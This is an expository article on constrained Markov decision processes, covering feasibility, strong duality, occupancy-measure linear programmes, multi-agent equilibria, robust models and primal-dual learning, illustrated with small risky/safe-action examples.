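# Constrained Markov decision processes: feasibility, optimality guarantees and the global optimum with several agents

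## The model and the guarantees one can ask of it

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a mathematical model of a decision-maker, usually called the agent, that must earn as much reward as possible over time while keeping one or more costs within set limits. Engineers have applied it to electric grids, communication networks, robots and finance. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, use it to define safe behaviour. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit the framework to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. Parts of the theory for one agent fail when several agents act at once, and even for one agent, "guarantee" can mean several different things.

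### States, actions and limits

A state $s$ describes the agent's situation. In each state the agent picks an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$, incurs a cost $c(s,a)$, and then moves to a new state. The process is called "Markov" because the probabilities of the new state depend only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state.

Rewards and costs that lie further off count for less. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies whatever happens $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, so an endless stream of rewards has a finite total: with $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 10. (Some papers stop the process after a fixed number of steps instead.) Write $J_r(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of rewards under policy $\pi$, and $J_{c_i}(\pi)$ for the expected discounted total of the $i$-th cost. The CMDP is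 then the problem

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_{c_i}(\pi) \le d_i, \quad i = 1,\dots,m,$$

where $d_i$ is the limit on the $i$-th cost. A policy that satisfies every constraint is feasible. Some authors replace costs with safety scores that have to stay above a floor, which only flips the signs.

The smallest interesting case has a single state and two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the normalised cost limit is 0.3. Normalised totals are multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so a cost of 1 at every step gives a total of 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the same limit in raw totals is 3 out of a possible 10. Always taking the risky action gives a normalised reward of 1 but breaks the limit, while always taking the safe action is feasible but gives no reward. An agent that takes the risky action with probability $p$ at every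 step has normalised reward $p$ and normalised cost $p$, so it does best within the limit by randomising with $p = 0.3$.

The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in each pair of state and action:

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(q_0(s,a) + \gamma\, q_1(s,a) + \gamma^2 q_2(s,a) + \cdots\bigr),$$

where $q_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $t$. In the example the share of the risky action is simply $p$. Normalised reward is the sum of $x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$ over all pairs, and normalised cost has the same form, so both are linear in $x$, which is why linear programming can solve the problem for a known finite model. Anyone who wants to put numbers in should watch the scale: Kushwaha and colleagues pass from raw to normalised totals without rescaling the limits.

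### A limit instead of a penalty

An alternative to a constraint is to subtract a fine from the reward, equal to the cost times a fixed weight. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of simulated test tasks, illustrates the problem with this approach through the example of a self-driving car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving becomes the most profitable policy. With a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

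Ray, Achiam and Amodei write in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the technical paper behind that announcement, that there is no invertible map from a safety requirement to the correct fine, or weight, that the designer could check before training. Too small a weight gives unsafe behaviour, and too large a weight may leave the agent unable to learn anything. Tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, according to Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. In the one-state example, with weight $w$ on the cost, each risky action is worth $1-w$. The agent always takes it when $w < 1$, never takes it when $w > 1$, and is indifferent when $w = 1$, so no weight singles out the policy of taking it 30 per cent of the time.

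The adjustable fine has a precise counterpart in optimisation theory. The Lagrangian is the objective plus each constraint's slack times a non-negative price $\lambda_i$, the multiplier:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi)\bigr).$$

For a feasible policy, every slack is zero or more, so with nonnegative multipliers its Lagrangian is at least as large as its reward. For any such multipliers, the highest Lagrangian over all policies is therefore an upper bound on the reward of every feasible policy. The dual problem is to find the multipliers that make this bound as low as possible. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best feasible reward, and strong duality means that this gap is zero. A primal-dual algorithm alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and updating the multipliers, raising those of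 violated constraints and lowering those of constraints with slack.

Theorems about the constraints' Lagrange multipliers usually assume the Slater condition, which requires some policy to keep every cost strictly below its limit. The margin is called the Slater constant. In the example it is 0.3, because the limit is 0.3 and the safe policy has zero cost. If the limit were 0, the safe policy would still be feasible, but the Slater condition would fail. Paternain and colleagues prove strong duality for a single agent under this condition, but strong duality can fail for teams.

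Some researchers doubt that constraints do much for AI safety, because someone still has to write the cost function, and a badly written cost function makes an agent unsafe just as a badly written reward does. On this view, constraints only move the problem of matching an agent's behaviour to its user's intentions from the reward function to the cost function. Ray and colleagues reply that people can teach cost functions by example, as they already do with reward functions. They conjecture that a learned rule such as "do not physically strike a human" would carry over to new tasks better than a learned reward for assembling a particular widget. The theorems about CMDPs don't test this conjecture, since they all take the cost function as given.

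### Four questions behind one word

A claim that a method guarantees safe and optimal behaviour raises four questions: whether any feasible policy exists, whether there is a best one among the feasible policies, whether the algorithm reaches it, and whether the constraints hold while the algorithm is still learning. Answering yes to one of these settles little about the others.

Papers often assume that the feasible set is not empty, as Kushwaha and colleagues do. If the safe action in the example had a cost of 0.4, no policy would meet the limit of 0.3, so no algorithm could find one. Li and Azizan (2024), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium*, raise a related difficulty with constraints on states. In certain regions the agent has not yet broken any constraint but inevitably will, as when a car is a metre from a wall and heading towards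 it at full speed.

A problem can have feasible policies but no best one. If the cost in the example had to stay strictly below 0.3, taking the risky action 29 per cent of the time would be feasible, 29.9 per cent would be better, and so on without end. Limits that include their endpoint prevent this for a single agent with a finite model, but whether an optimal policy exists becomes a serious question again with several agents.

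An algorithm may also fail to find an optimal policy even when one exists. Many convergence proofs guarantee only a stationary point, where small changes to the policy bring no first-order improvement. A stationary point can be far from the global optimum, the feasible policy with the highest objective in the permitted class. Many theorems also apply to an average of all the policies the algorithm used along the way, or to one picked at random from them, rather than to the last iterate, which is the policy it has when it stops. An algorithm that uses "always risky" in three rounds out of ten and "always safe" in the other seven has an average cost of exactly 0.3, but in those three rounds its policy costs more than three times the limit.

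*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) includes a table of methods that lists safety during learning, safety after convergence and optimality separately. Of the listed methods that learn by live interaction under a limit on an expected total, almost none has a safety guarantee during training; DOPE is an exception. The surveys sometimes disagree about what counts as a guarantee. Kushwaha and colleagues credit Constrained Policy Optimization, a well-known method from 2017, with nearly satisfying the constraints at every update, while Wachi and colleagues list no safety guarantee for it, either during learning or after convergence. The underlying bound allows an overshoot proportional to $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, a factor of 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, which is presumably why Wachi and colleagues are stricter. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that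 a CMDP does not by itself describe how to achieve safe exploration, and they recommend measuring it by the average cost over the whole of training.

### What a limit on an expected total permits

A constraint on $J_c$ limits the average cost over many runs, so single runs may exceed the limit. In the one-state example, an agent could choose at random, once at the start, to take the risky action forever with probability 0.3 or the safe action forever with probability 0.7. Its expected normalised cost would be 0.3, exactly at the limit, but three runs in ten would have a cost of 1.

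Wachi and colleagues classify the stricter alternatives. One can require the total cost to stay within the limit in every run, or the cost at every step to stay within a limit. A limit of 0.3 on every step rules out the risky action entirely, while a limit on the total in every run allows it if the agent keeps track of the cost so far. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the raw budget is 3. Three risky actions at the start use up $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$, and a fourth would bring the total to 3.44, so the agent must then play safe for nine steps, until the discounted cost of another risky action fits within the remaining budget. Wachi and colleagues use this bookkeeping to turn a limit on a run's total into a limit at each step, where the next cost cannot exceed the remaining budget, rescaled for discounting. A policy without such a memory cannot safely take any risk here, because with any fixed positive probability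 of the risky action, four in a row will sometimes happen.

The stricter requirements usually reduce reward, as Wachi and colleagues note. Limiting an expected total still gives some protection against rare disasters. The probability of visiting an unsafe state at least once cannot exceed the expected number of visits, so keeping the expected undiscounted count at or below 0.05 keeps the chance of any visit to at most 5 per cent. Discounting weakens this guarantee because late visits add little to the total.

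### Several agents

A constrained Markov game extends the constrained Markov decision process to several agents. Each agent has its own reward, the agents' choices jointly determine the next state, and their policies are subject to cost constraints. A shared constraint depends on all the agents' policies and binds all of them. Collision avoidance is the usual example, since whether two cars collide depends on what both drivers do. In a team, all agents have the same reward. Chen, Huang and Zhou (2024), in *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the average of the agents' individual rewards.

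Under a product policy for several agents, each agent randomises independently given the state, so the probability of a joint action is the product of the individual probabilities. Under a correlated policy, the agents' choices may depend on a shared signal. For example, two drivers, A and B, who should each go first half of the time at a crossing can follow a traffic light and never collide. If each tosses a private coin instead, both go at once a quarter of the time. The traffic light is an even mixture of two product policies, "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits", but the mixture is not a product policy, and this is how strong duality can fail for teams. For a team, "global optimum" means the best feasible product policy unless the text says otherwise, although a correlated policy may do better.

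Alatur, He and colleagues (2023) observe in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* that when agents have their own rewards, there may be no single policy that is best for all of them. Researchers generally look for an equilibrium instead. A constrained Nash equilibrium is a feasible joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying the constraints. Because the costs are joint, the changes open to one agent depend on the other agents' policies. *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (2024) measures the distance from equilibrium by the constrained Nash gap, which is the largest improvement any one agent could obtain by a permitted change.

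An equilibrium in this sense can earn less than the global optimum. Suppose two agents in the one-state example share a limit of 0.3 on their summed cost. A risky action earns agent 1 a reward of 1 and agent 2 a reward of 2. If they take it with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the constraint is $p_1 + p_2 \le 0.3$. Every split that uses up the limit is a constrained Nash equilibrium, because neither agent can take more risk without breaking the constraint and neither gains by taking less. If the two are a team that maximises the summed reward, the global optimum is $p_1 = 0$, $p_2 = 0.3$, which earns 0.6. The split $p_1 = 0.3$, $p_2 = 0$ earns 0.3 and is still an equilibrium, since the team gains only if both agents change together.

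If the agents are separate parties, "global optimum" has no meaning until somebody chooses a measure of welfare, which the game itself does not determine. Maximising the sum of rewards favours agent 2 entirely. Maximising the lower of the two rewards gives $p_1 = 0.2$ and $p_2 = 0.1$, with a reward of 0.2 for each agent.

The example is also a potential game. This means that a single function, the potential, changes by exactly an agent's gain whenever that agent alone changes its policy. Here the potential is $p_1 + 2p_2$. Alatur and colleagues prove that a feasible policy that maximises the potential is always a constrained Nash equilibrium. In a team, the potential is the common reward, so its maximum is also the global optimum. In general, the maximum need not be good for any agent. The potential of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, is highest when both prisoners confess.

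Theorems about games often need a strong Slater condition, which requires that each agent can satisfy its own constraints with a margin, whatever the other agents do. The shared limit above violates this condition, because if agent 1 always takes the risky action, agent 2 has no way to satisfy the constraint with a margin. A separate limit of 0.3 for each agent would satisfy the condition.

### Kinds of evidence

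An existence theorem can establish that a feasible policy, an optimal policy or an equilibrium exists, often without giving a practical way to find it. A convergence proof applies to a particular algorithm under stated assumptions, and the reader has to check what the algorithm converges to and whether the constraints hold before it converges. A counterexample, however small, refutes a general claim but does not show how often such cases arise. Complexity results describe how much computation a problem's hardest instances require, and these may be very different from the instances found in practice. Experiments measure the reward and cost of trained policies on particular tasks, but unless someone has computed the optimum independently, a high score cannot show that no better feasible policy exists.

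## Existence and duality theorems for a single decision-maker

For one agent with a known finite model, linear programming shows whether any policy is feasible. If so, an optimal feasible policy exists, and the same calculation finds it. The theory represents a policy by its occupancy measure instead of its action probabilities. All totals and limits below are normalised but keep their original symbols.

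### The linear programme

Changing the action probabilities in one state also changes how often the agent visits every later state. The reward $J_r(\pi)$ is therefore, in general, neither convex nor concave in the policy. The reward and the costs are linear in the occupancy measure $x$, so the only difficulty is determining which measures a policy can produce.

Let $\mu(s)$ be the probability that the agent starts in state $s$, and $P(s\mid s',a')$ the probability that it moves to $s$ after taking action $a'$ in state $s'$. The agent can be in $s$ because it started there, which contributes $(1-\gamma)\mu(s)$, or because it has just arrived from another pair $(s',a')$, one step later and so discounted once more. This gives one flow equation for each state:

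$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a').$$

The measure of every policy satisfies these equations, even if the policy bases its choices on the whole history. Conversely, any non-negative $x$ that satisfies them belongs to some policy, which one recovers by dividing:

$$\pi(a\mid s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} x(s,a')}.$$

In a state with zero share, the action probabilities can be anything. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) gives a short proof that this policy produces $x$. Once the action probabilities are fixed, the flow equations are a linear system in the states' shares, which has exactly one solution because $\gamma < 1$. The original shares and those of the recovered policy both solve this system, so they are the same. The recovered policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities depend only on the current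 state. A stationary policy can therefore match the reward and all the costs of any policy.

Szepesvári's two-state model illustrates the formula. In the left state the agent can stay or move right, and from the right state it never returns. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a start on the left, an agent that always stays has share 1 on "left, stay", while an agent that moves at once has share 0.1 on "left, move" and 0.9 on the right. Averaging these two measures gives shares of 0.5 on "left, stay", 0.05 on "left, move" and 0.45 on the right. The formula turns these shares into a policy that moves with probability $0.05/0.55 = 1/11$ at each step on the left. Averaging the two policies' action probabilities would instead give a probability of 1/2, and that policy spends about 18 per cent of its time on the left, compared with 55 per cent for the policy from the formula. Only averaging the measures mixes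 rewards and costs in proportion.

The constrained problem is now to find the non-negative $x$ with the highest reward,

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,x(s,a),$$

among those that satisfy the flow equations and keep each cost $\sum_{s,a} c_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)$ at or below its limit $d_i$.

The objective and constraints are linear in the occupation measure. With a single constraint, feasibility can be checked by solving an ordinary Markov decision problem for the policy with the lowest constrained cost and comparing that cost with the limit.

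### Existence, and how much the best policy randomises

The feasible measures form a bounded set because the flow equations force the shares to sum to 1, and the set is closed because the limits include their endpoints. A linear function has a maximum on any nonempty, closed, bounded set, and the division formula turns the maximising measure into a stationary policy. Therefore, a finite discounted problem has an optimal stationary policy whenever it has a feasible policy. Szepesvári credits the linear programme and the sufficiency of stationary policies to Altman's 1999 book.

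Versions of the result hold in more general models. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* (1995) proves that feasibility implies an optimal policy even when the objective and the constraints combine totals with different discount factors. *Denumerable Constrained Markov Decision Processes and Finite Approximations* extends the optimality of stationary policies to countably many states and actions, but the linear programme then has countably many variables. *Expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints* treats undiscounted totals and does not require costs to be bounded below. Infinite models still need some condition in place of finiteness. For example, an agent choosing among actions numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with rewards 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, has no best action, with or without constraints.

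The linear programme also bounds how much the policy has to randomise. Some optimal solution lies at a corner of the feasible set, and a corner has at most as many positive shares as there are flow equations and cost limits together. Suppose the policy visits $k$ states and there are $m$ cost limits. The flow equations of the unvisited states drop out, so at most $k+m$ shares are positive. Each visited state has at least one, which leaves at most $m$ for additional actions. With one cost limit, some optimal policy therefore randomises in at most one state, and there between two actions. Without cost limits, some optimal policy doesn't randomise at all, which is the familiar result for ordinary decision problems. The example with the risky and the safe action has one state and one limit, and its optimum randomises between the two actions, the most the bound allows.

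A policy that randomises in one state may still do so at every step forever, as the agent in that example does when it takes the risk with probability 0.3. *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) describes optimal policies for which the number of constraints limits the randomisation along any single run. In the example with $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent can take the risk for three steps, which costs 0.271, take it at the fourth step with probability 0.398, and then play safe forever. The expected cost and expected reward are both 0.3, and the agent randomises only once. Single runs cost either 0.271 or 0.344. This policy's choices depend on the step as well as the state.

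If $\gamma \ge 1/2$, an agent that tracks its remaining budget does not need to randomise. It takes every risk that the remaining budget allows, and its total cost and reward both approach 0.3. Randomising is necessary here only because policies are restricted to stationary ones.

### Dependence on the starting state

An ordinary decision problem has a policy that is best from every starting state. A constrained one may not, as Szepesvári shows with the two-state model. Staying on the left earns no reward, while moving right or already being on the right earns 1. The constraint requires the expected total of a second score to be nonnegative. Moving right subtracts 1 from this score, being on the right adds 1, and staying on the left leaves it unchanged. For simplicity, $\gamma = 0$, so only the first action counts.

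Let the agent start on the left with probability $\beta$. Starts on the right raise the second score, and moves from the left lower it. Up to $\beta = 1/2$, the starts on the right offset every move, so the agent should always move. Above that, the best stationary policy stays with probability $(2\beta-1)/\beta$, which is 2/3 at $\beta = 0.75$ and 1 at $\beta = 1$. An agent on the left should thus act differently depending on how likely it was to start elsewhere. In this range, the best randomised policy earns $2(1-\beta)$, twice as much as the only feasible deterministic policy, which never moves.

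The example conflicts with Bellman's principle of optimality, a basic idea of dynamic programming. Under this principle, the remaining decisions of an optimal policy are optimal for the state the agent has reached, whatever has happened so far. At $\beta = 0.75$, the optimal policy isn't even feasible for an agent that is certain to start on the left. Haviv (1996), in *On constrained Markov decision processes*, showed that the same conflict can arise in the middle of a run, in a model that uses the long-run average instead of the discounted total.

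Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, work through Haviv's numerical example. With probability 1/2, the agent enters a set of states it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20 per cent of its time in bad states. Otherwise it reaches a state $y$ and chooses between action $a$, which leads to \$10 a step, and action $b$, which leads to \$20 a step and 10 per cent of the time in bad states. The expected share of time in bad states must not exceed 12.5 per cent. Calculated from the start, the expected share under $b$ is $(20+10)/2 = 15$ per cent, so the agent must choose $a$. An agent that began in $y$ would choose $b$, because 10 per cent is within the limit.

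Chong and colleagues restore the principle by updating the limit as the process unfolds. The unlucky half of the runs uses 0.1 of the 0.125. That leaves 0.025 for the other half, so the limit in $y$ is 0.025/0.5 = 0.05, and under that limit $a$ is the right choice. More generally, they prove that under their optimality conditions, a policy that is optimal from the start is optimal from every state it can reach, once the limit there takes account of the other branches.

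One can fairly object that an agent in $y$ knows it has escaped the unlucky branch, so what would have happened there should no longer matter. Chong and colleagues call this concern legitimate. Haviv proposes putting the limit on each run instead of on the average over runs. In his example, though, half of the runs spend 20 per cent of their time in bad states whatever the agent does, so a limit of 12.5 per cent on every run would leave no feasible policy. This fits Chong and colleagues' proposed maxim that a constraint should cover only what the agent can control.

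### Why the duality gap is zero

Let $v(d)$ be the highest reward that any policy can earn under the limits $d = (d_1,\dots,d_m)$. Loosening a limit never lowers $v$, and $v$ is also concave. If we mix the best measures for limits $d$ and $d'$ half and half, the mixture satisfies the flow equations, so it belongs to a policy. Its costs are at most the average of the two sets of limits, and its reward is the average of $v(d)$ and $v(d')$. The best reward under the averaged limits is therefore at least as high as that average. The same argument holds for any other proportions.

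At any point in the interior of its domain, a concave function has a line that touches its graph there and never passes below it (with several constraints, a plane). Call the slopes of this line $\lambda_i$. They are non-negative because $v$ never falls as the limits loosen. For all other limits $d'$,

$$v(d') \le v(d) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(d'_i-d_i).$$

Now take any policy $\pi$, feasible or not, and choose its own costs as the limits, $d'_i = J_{c_i}(\pi)$. The policy is feasible for those limits, so $J_r(\pi) \le v(d')$, and therefore

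$$J_r(\pi) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\bigl(d_i - J_{c_i}(\pi)\bigr) \le v(d).$$

The left side is the Lagrangian. At these multipliers, no policy has a Lagrangian above the best feasible reward. The highest Lagrangian is also never below that reward, so the two are equal and the duality gap is zero. It also follows that each multiplier is the rate at which the best reward rises as its limit loosens.

In the risky/safe example, $v(d) = d$ for limits between 0 and 1, so the slope at 0.3 is 1. We can check this with the Lagrangian, which is $p + \lambda(0.3 - p)$ for a policy that takes the risk with probability $p$. Its maximum over $p$ is $1 - 0.7\lambda$ when $\lambda < 1$ (at $p = 1$) and $0.3\lambda$ when $\lambda > 1$ (at $p = 0$). The lowest upper bound is 0.3, at $\lambda = 1$, where these lines cross, and the policy $p = 0.3$ achieves it.

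Paternain and colleagues prove the theorem similarly for states and actions in closed, bounded continuous sets. They take the convexity of the set of measures from earlier work by Vivek Borkar, deduce that $v$ is concave, and assume the Slater condition. A finite model has zero gap even without that condition, because the graph of $v$ consists of finitely many flat pieces and has a touching plane even at the edge of the domain, where the limits are as tight as they can be. Altman's method for approximating infinite state spaces by finite ones, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, also needs no Slater-type condition.

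What the Slater condition adds is a bound on the multipliers. Suppose a policy $\tilde\pi$ keeps every cost at least $\xi$ below its limit. At the best multipliers its Lagrangian is at least $J_r(\tilde\pi) + \xi\sum_i\lambda_i$ and at most $v(d)$, so

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \le \frac{v(d) - J_r(\tilde\pi)}{\xi}.$$

In the example, the safe policy gives $(0.3-0)/0.3 = 1$, the exact multiplier. With rewards between 0 and 1, the right side is at most $1/\xi$. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) uses this looser bound to fix in advance the interval that its algorithm searches for the multiplier.

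Without the condition, there may be no such interval to search. If the limit in the example were 0, every multiplier from 1 upwards would be a best one. With continuous actions, there may be no best multiplier. Suppose the agent chooses a number $a$ between 0 and 1, with reward $\sqrt a$, cost $a$ and limit 0. The only feasible choice is $a = 0$, with reward 0. For $\lambda \ge 1/2$, the maximum of the Lagrangian over $a$ is $1/(4\lambda)$, which approaches 0 as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches it. The duality gap is therefore zero, but no finite multiplier attains the dual value.

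### The right value without the right policy

At $\lambda = 1$ the Lagrangian of the example is $p + 0.3 - p = 0.3$ for every $p$, so every policy maximises it, including the infeasible one that always takes the risk. An engineer who computed the best multiplier, subtracted the cost times that multiplier from the reward and ran a standard planner on the result would find the right value, 0.3, but could get an infeasible policy.

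The same difficulty arises beyond this small example. Szepesvári points out that a problem with a single reward and no constraints always has a deterministic solution. So if every deterministic policy is suboptimal for the constrained problem, maximising the Lagrangian at the best multiplier can't be enough to solve it. He compares the situation to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three moves with equal probability, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the equal mixture is safe once the opponent can react. The multiplier in a constrained problem corresponds to the opponent, because it would increase if the agent always took the risk.

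To be certified as optimal, a policy must maximise the Lagrangian, be feasible, and use up every limit whose multiplier is positive. These conditions are the direct counterpart of those that Chong and colleagues state for the long-run average. Always taking the risk is infeasible, and always playing safe leaves the whole limit unused even though its multiplier is positive. Of the stationary policies, only $p = 0.3$ satisfies all three conditions.

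Paternain and colleagues write that when the duality gap is zero, the constrained problem and the problem with a weighted penalty are essentially equivalent. This holds for the values and for the curve of trade-offs between reward and cost, but a solution of the penalised problem need not solve the constrained one. Rozada and colleagues warn that recovering an optimal policy can be hard even when the best multiplier is known. Szepesvári relates this to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that any goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. No single reward on the same states and actions can make a randomising policy the only optimal one, so constrained problems are an exception to the hypothesis on a narrow reading.

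When no policy is feasible, no finite multiplier is optimal. If the safe action costs 0.4 instead of 0 and the limit stays at 0.3, the cost is $0.4 + 0.6p$ and the Lagrangian is $p - \lambda(0.1 + 0.6p)$. Once $\lambda$ exceeds 5/3, the Lagrangian's maximum over $p$ is $-0.1\lambda$, which decreases without bound as $\lambda$ grows. A primal-dual algorithm raises the multiplier in every round because the violation is always at least 0.1. Paternain and colleagues describe an infeasible problem as one with an infinite multiplier.

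A large multiplier does not prove that a problem is infeasible. In the dial example with a limit of 0.0001, a feasible optimum exists and its multiplier is 50, because near zero a small increase in cost raises the reward a lot.

### Restricted policies

The proof requires the mixture of two measures to belong to a permitted policy. If the agent in the example may use only deterministic policies, its choices are $p = 0$ and $p = 1$, and the best feasible reward is 0. The two lines that determine the dual value belong to these two policies, so the dual value is still 0.3 and the duality gap is 0.3.

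In practice a neural network usually represents the policy, and no network can represent every policy exactly. Paternain and colleagues measure the shortfall by a number $\varepsilon$: for any policy, some setting of the network comes so close that in every state the absolute differences in action probabilities add up to at most $\varepsilon$. Errors build up as the agent moves through the states, but discounting keeps them in check, and the two occupancy measures differ in total by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If rewards and costs are at most 1 in size, the dual value $D_\theta$ of the network problem then satisfies

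$$v(d) \;\ge\; D_\theta \;\ge\; v(d) - \bigl(1 + \textstyle\sum_i\lambda_i\bigr)\,\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the best multipliers after one tightens every limit by $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. (Paternain and colleagues print the bound for raw totals, but their derivation leaves out a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it fits normalised ones.)

The tightening also shows why the network class contains a good feasible policy. When the network approximates the best policy for the tightened limits, it overshoots those limits by at most the amount of the tightening, so it meets the original limits. Its reward satisfies the same lower bound, and the gap within the network class is at most the last term above.

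The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on the discount factor. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an error of $\varepsilon = 0.01$ makes the last term at least 1, which is the full range of a reward normalised to lie between 0 and 1, so the bound is uninformative. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and multipliers that sum to 1, the loss can be as large as 0.2, and the theorem still requires that some policy meet every limit with 0.1 to spare. Paternain and colleagues also concede that the theorem doesn't cover most networks in use, because these output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions. An optimal policy may need to choose between two separate actions without ever taking those in between, which a normal distribution can't represent.

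They illustrate the effect on a grid where an agent must cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and must avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap grew when they forced larger blocks of squares to share the same action probabilities, and with the largest blocks the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

### Deterministic policies in continuous spaces

Designers often have good reason to want a deterministic policy. Szepesvári notes that a website that chooses at random what each customer sees raises questions of accountability and explanation, and the same goes for autonomous cars. In finite models, requiring a deterministic policy can lower the best achievable reward, and it also makes the optimum hard to compute. Rozada and colleagues prove that in many continuous models the requirement does not lower the best achievable reward.

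The condition is that neither the starting distribution nor any transition gives positive probability to any single state. The state then provides the randomness. Suppose the agent in the risky/safe example also sees, at each step, a new random number, uniform between 0 and 1, that doesn't affect reward or cost. The rule "take the risk if the number is below 0.3" is deterministic and has the same expected reward and cost as the coin.

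The occupancy measures of deterministic policies don't form a convex set even here, so the proof by Paternain and colleagues doesn't apply. Rozada and colleagues work with the set of attainable pairs of reward and constraint totals. Building on results by Eugene Feinberg and Alexey Piunovskiy, they show that deterministic policies attain every pair that randomised policies attain, and that the set of these pairs is convex. Convexity and the Slater condition together imply a zero duality gap. The condition on transitions holds for a machine with linear dynamics and Gaussian noise, but not for a noiseless simulator.

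### An uncertain model

These results assume that the agent knows the transition probabilities, or at least that there is one true set of them for judging a policy. A robust version of the problem allows a range of possible models and requires each constraint to hold in the worst of them, while the agent maximises its worst-case reward. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that this version can have a positive duality gap.

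The example has two states. The agent starts in the first, where one action keeps it there for certain. The other action keeps it there with a probability $q$, which can be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75, and otherwise sends it to the second state. From the second state, the agent always returns to the first at the next step. The discount factor is 0.5. The reward is the share of time in the first state, and the constraint sets a minimum share for the second.

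For the reward the worst case is $q = 0.25$, since the agent then leaves most often. For the constraint it is $q = 0.75$. One policy therefore has two relevant occupancy measures, one for the reward and another for the constraint, and the proof of concavity breaks down. From the formulas of Ma and colleagues one can work out the best worst-case reward when the guaranteed share of the second state must be at least $C$:

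$$\frac{1-C}{1+2C}.$$

The graph of this function sags below the straight line between its endpoints, where a concave function would lie on or above it. The dual value lies on the line. At $C = 0.05$ the best stationary policy earns about 0.864, the dual value is about 0.877, and the gap is about 0.014. (Ma and colleagues print a much larger gap, but for a required share of one half, and no policy in their model can guarantee more than one ninth. The theorem survives the slip.)

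A single random choice at the start closes the gap in this example. If the agent commits forever to the uncertain action with probability 0.45, and otherwise to the certain one, it guarantees a share of 0.05 and earns 0.877. With a known model, such a choice adds nothing, because some stationary policy has the same occupancy measure. With an uncertain model, it can expand what the agent can attain, so the gap depends on which policies are allowed. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 proof of strong duality by Zhang and co-authors that uses a different space of policies, and also note that a positive gap alone doesn't rule out a primal-dual algorithm reaching the optimum.

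## Convergence theorems for a single learner

Linear programming requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent rarely has. Most learning algorithms therefore work with the Lagrangian and adjust a policy and a multiplier in turn. Because the duality gap is zero, the optimal multiplier gives the optimal value, but in the risky/safe example the optimal multiplier, 1, did not determine the policy. Learning algorithms have the same problem, so many convergence theorems give guarantees only for an average of policies.

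### The primal-dual update

Take a single cost with limit $d$, in normalised totals, and start with the multiplier at $\lambda_1 = 0$. In round $t$ the algorithm first finds a policy $\pi_t$ that maximises $J_r(\pi) - \lambda_t J_c(\pi)$, which is an ordinary decision problem with reward $r - \lambda_t c$. It then moves the multiplier in proportion to the violation, with step size $\eta$:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\{0,\ \lambda_t + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_t) - d)\}.$$

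Suppose $\eta = 0.9$ in the risky/safe example, where the limit is 0.3. In the first round the multiplier is 0, so the agent always takes the risky action. Its cost of 1 exceeds the limit by 0.7, and the multiplier rises to 0.63. In the second round a risky action is still worth $1 - 0.63 = 0.37$, so the agent takes it again and the multiplier rises to 1.26. In the third round a risky action is worth $-0.26$, so the agent plays safe. This keeps it 0.3 below the limit, and the multiplier falls to 0.99. Because the multiplier is now just under 1, the agent goes back to always taking the risky action in the fourth round.

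From the third round on, the multipliers repeat every ten rounds, and the agent takes the risk in three of every ten. Its average cost and average reward over a cycle are both exactly 0.3, but no single round has a policy near $p = 0.3$.

The average comes out right for a general reason. Each round raises the multiplier by at least $\eta$ times the violation, so adding up $T$ rounds gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T \bigl(J_c(\pi_t) - d\bigr) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

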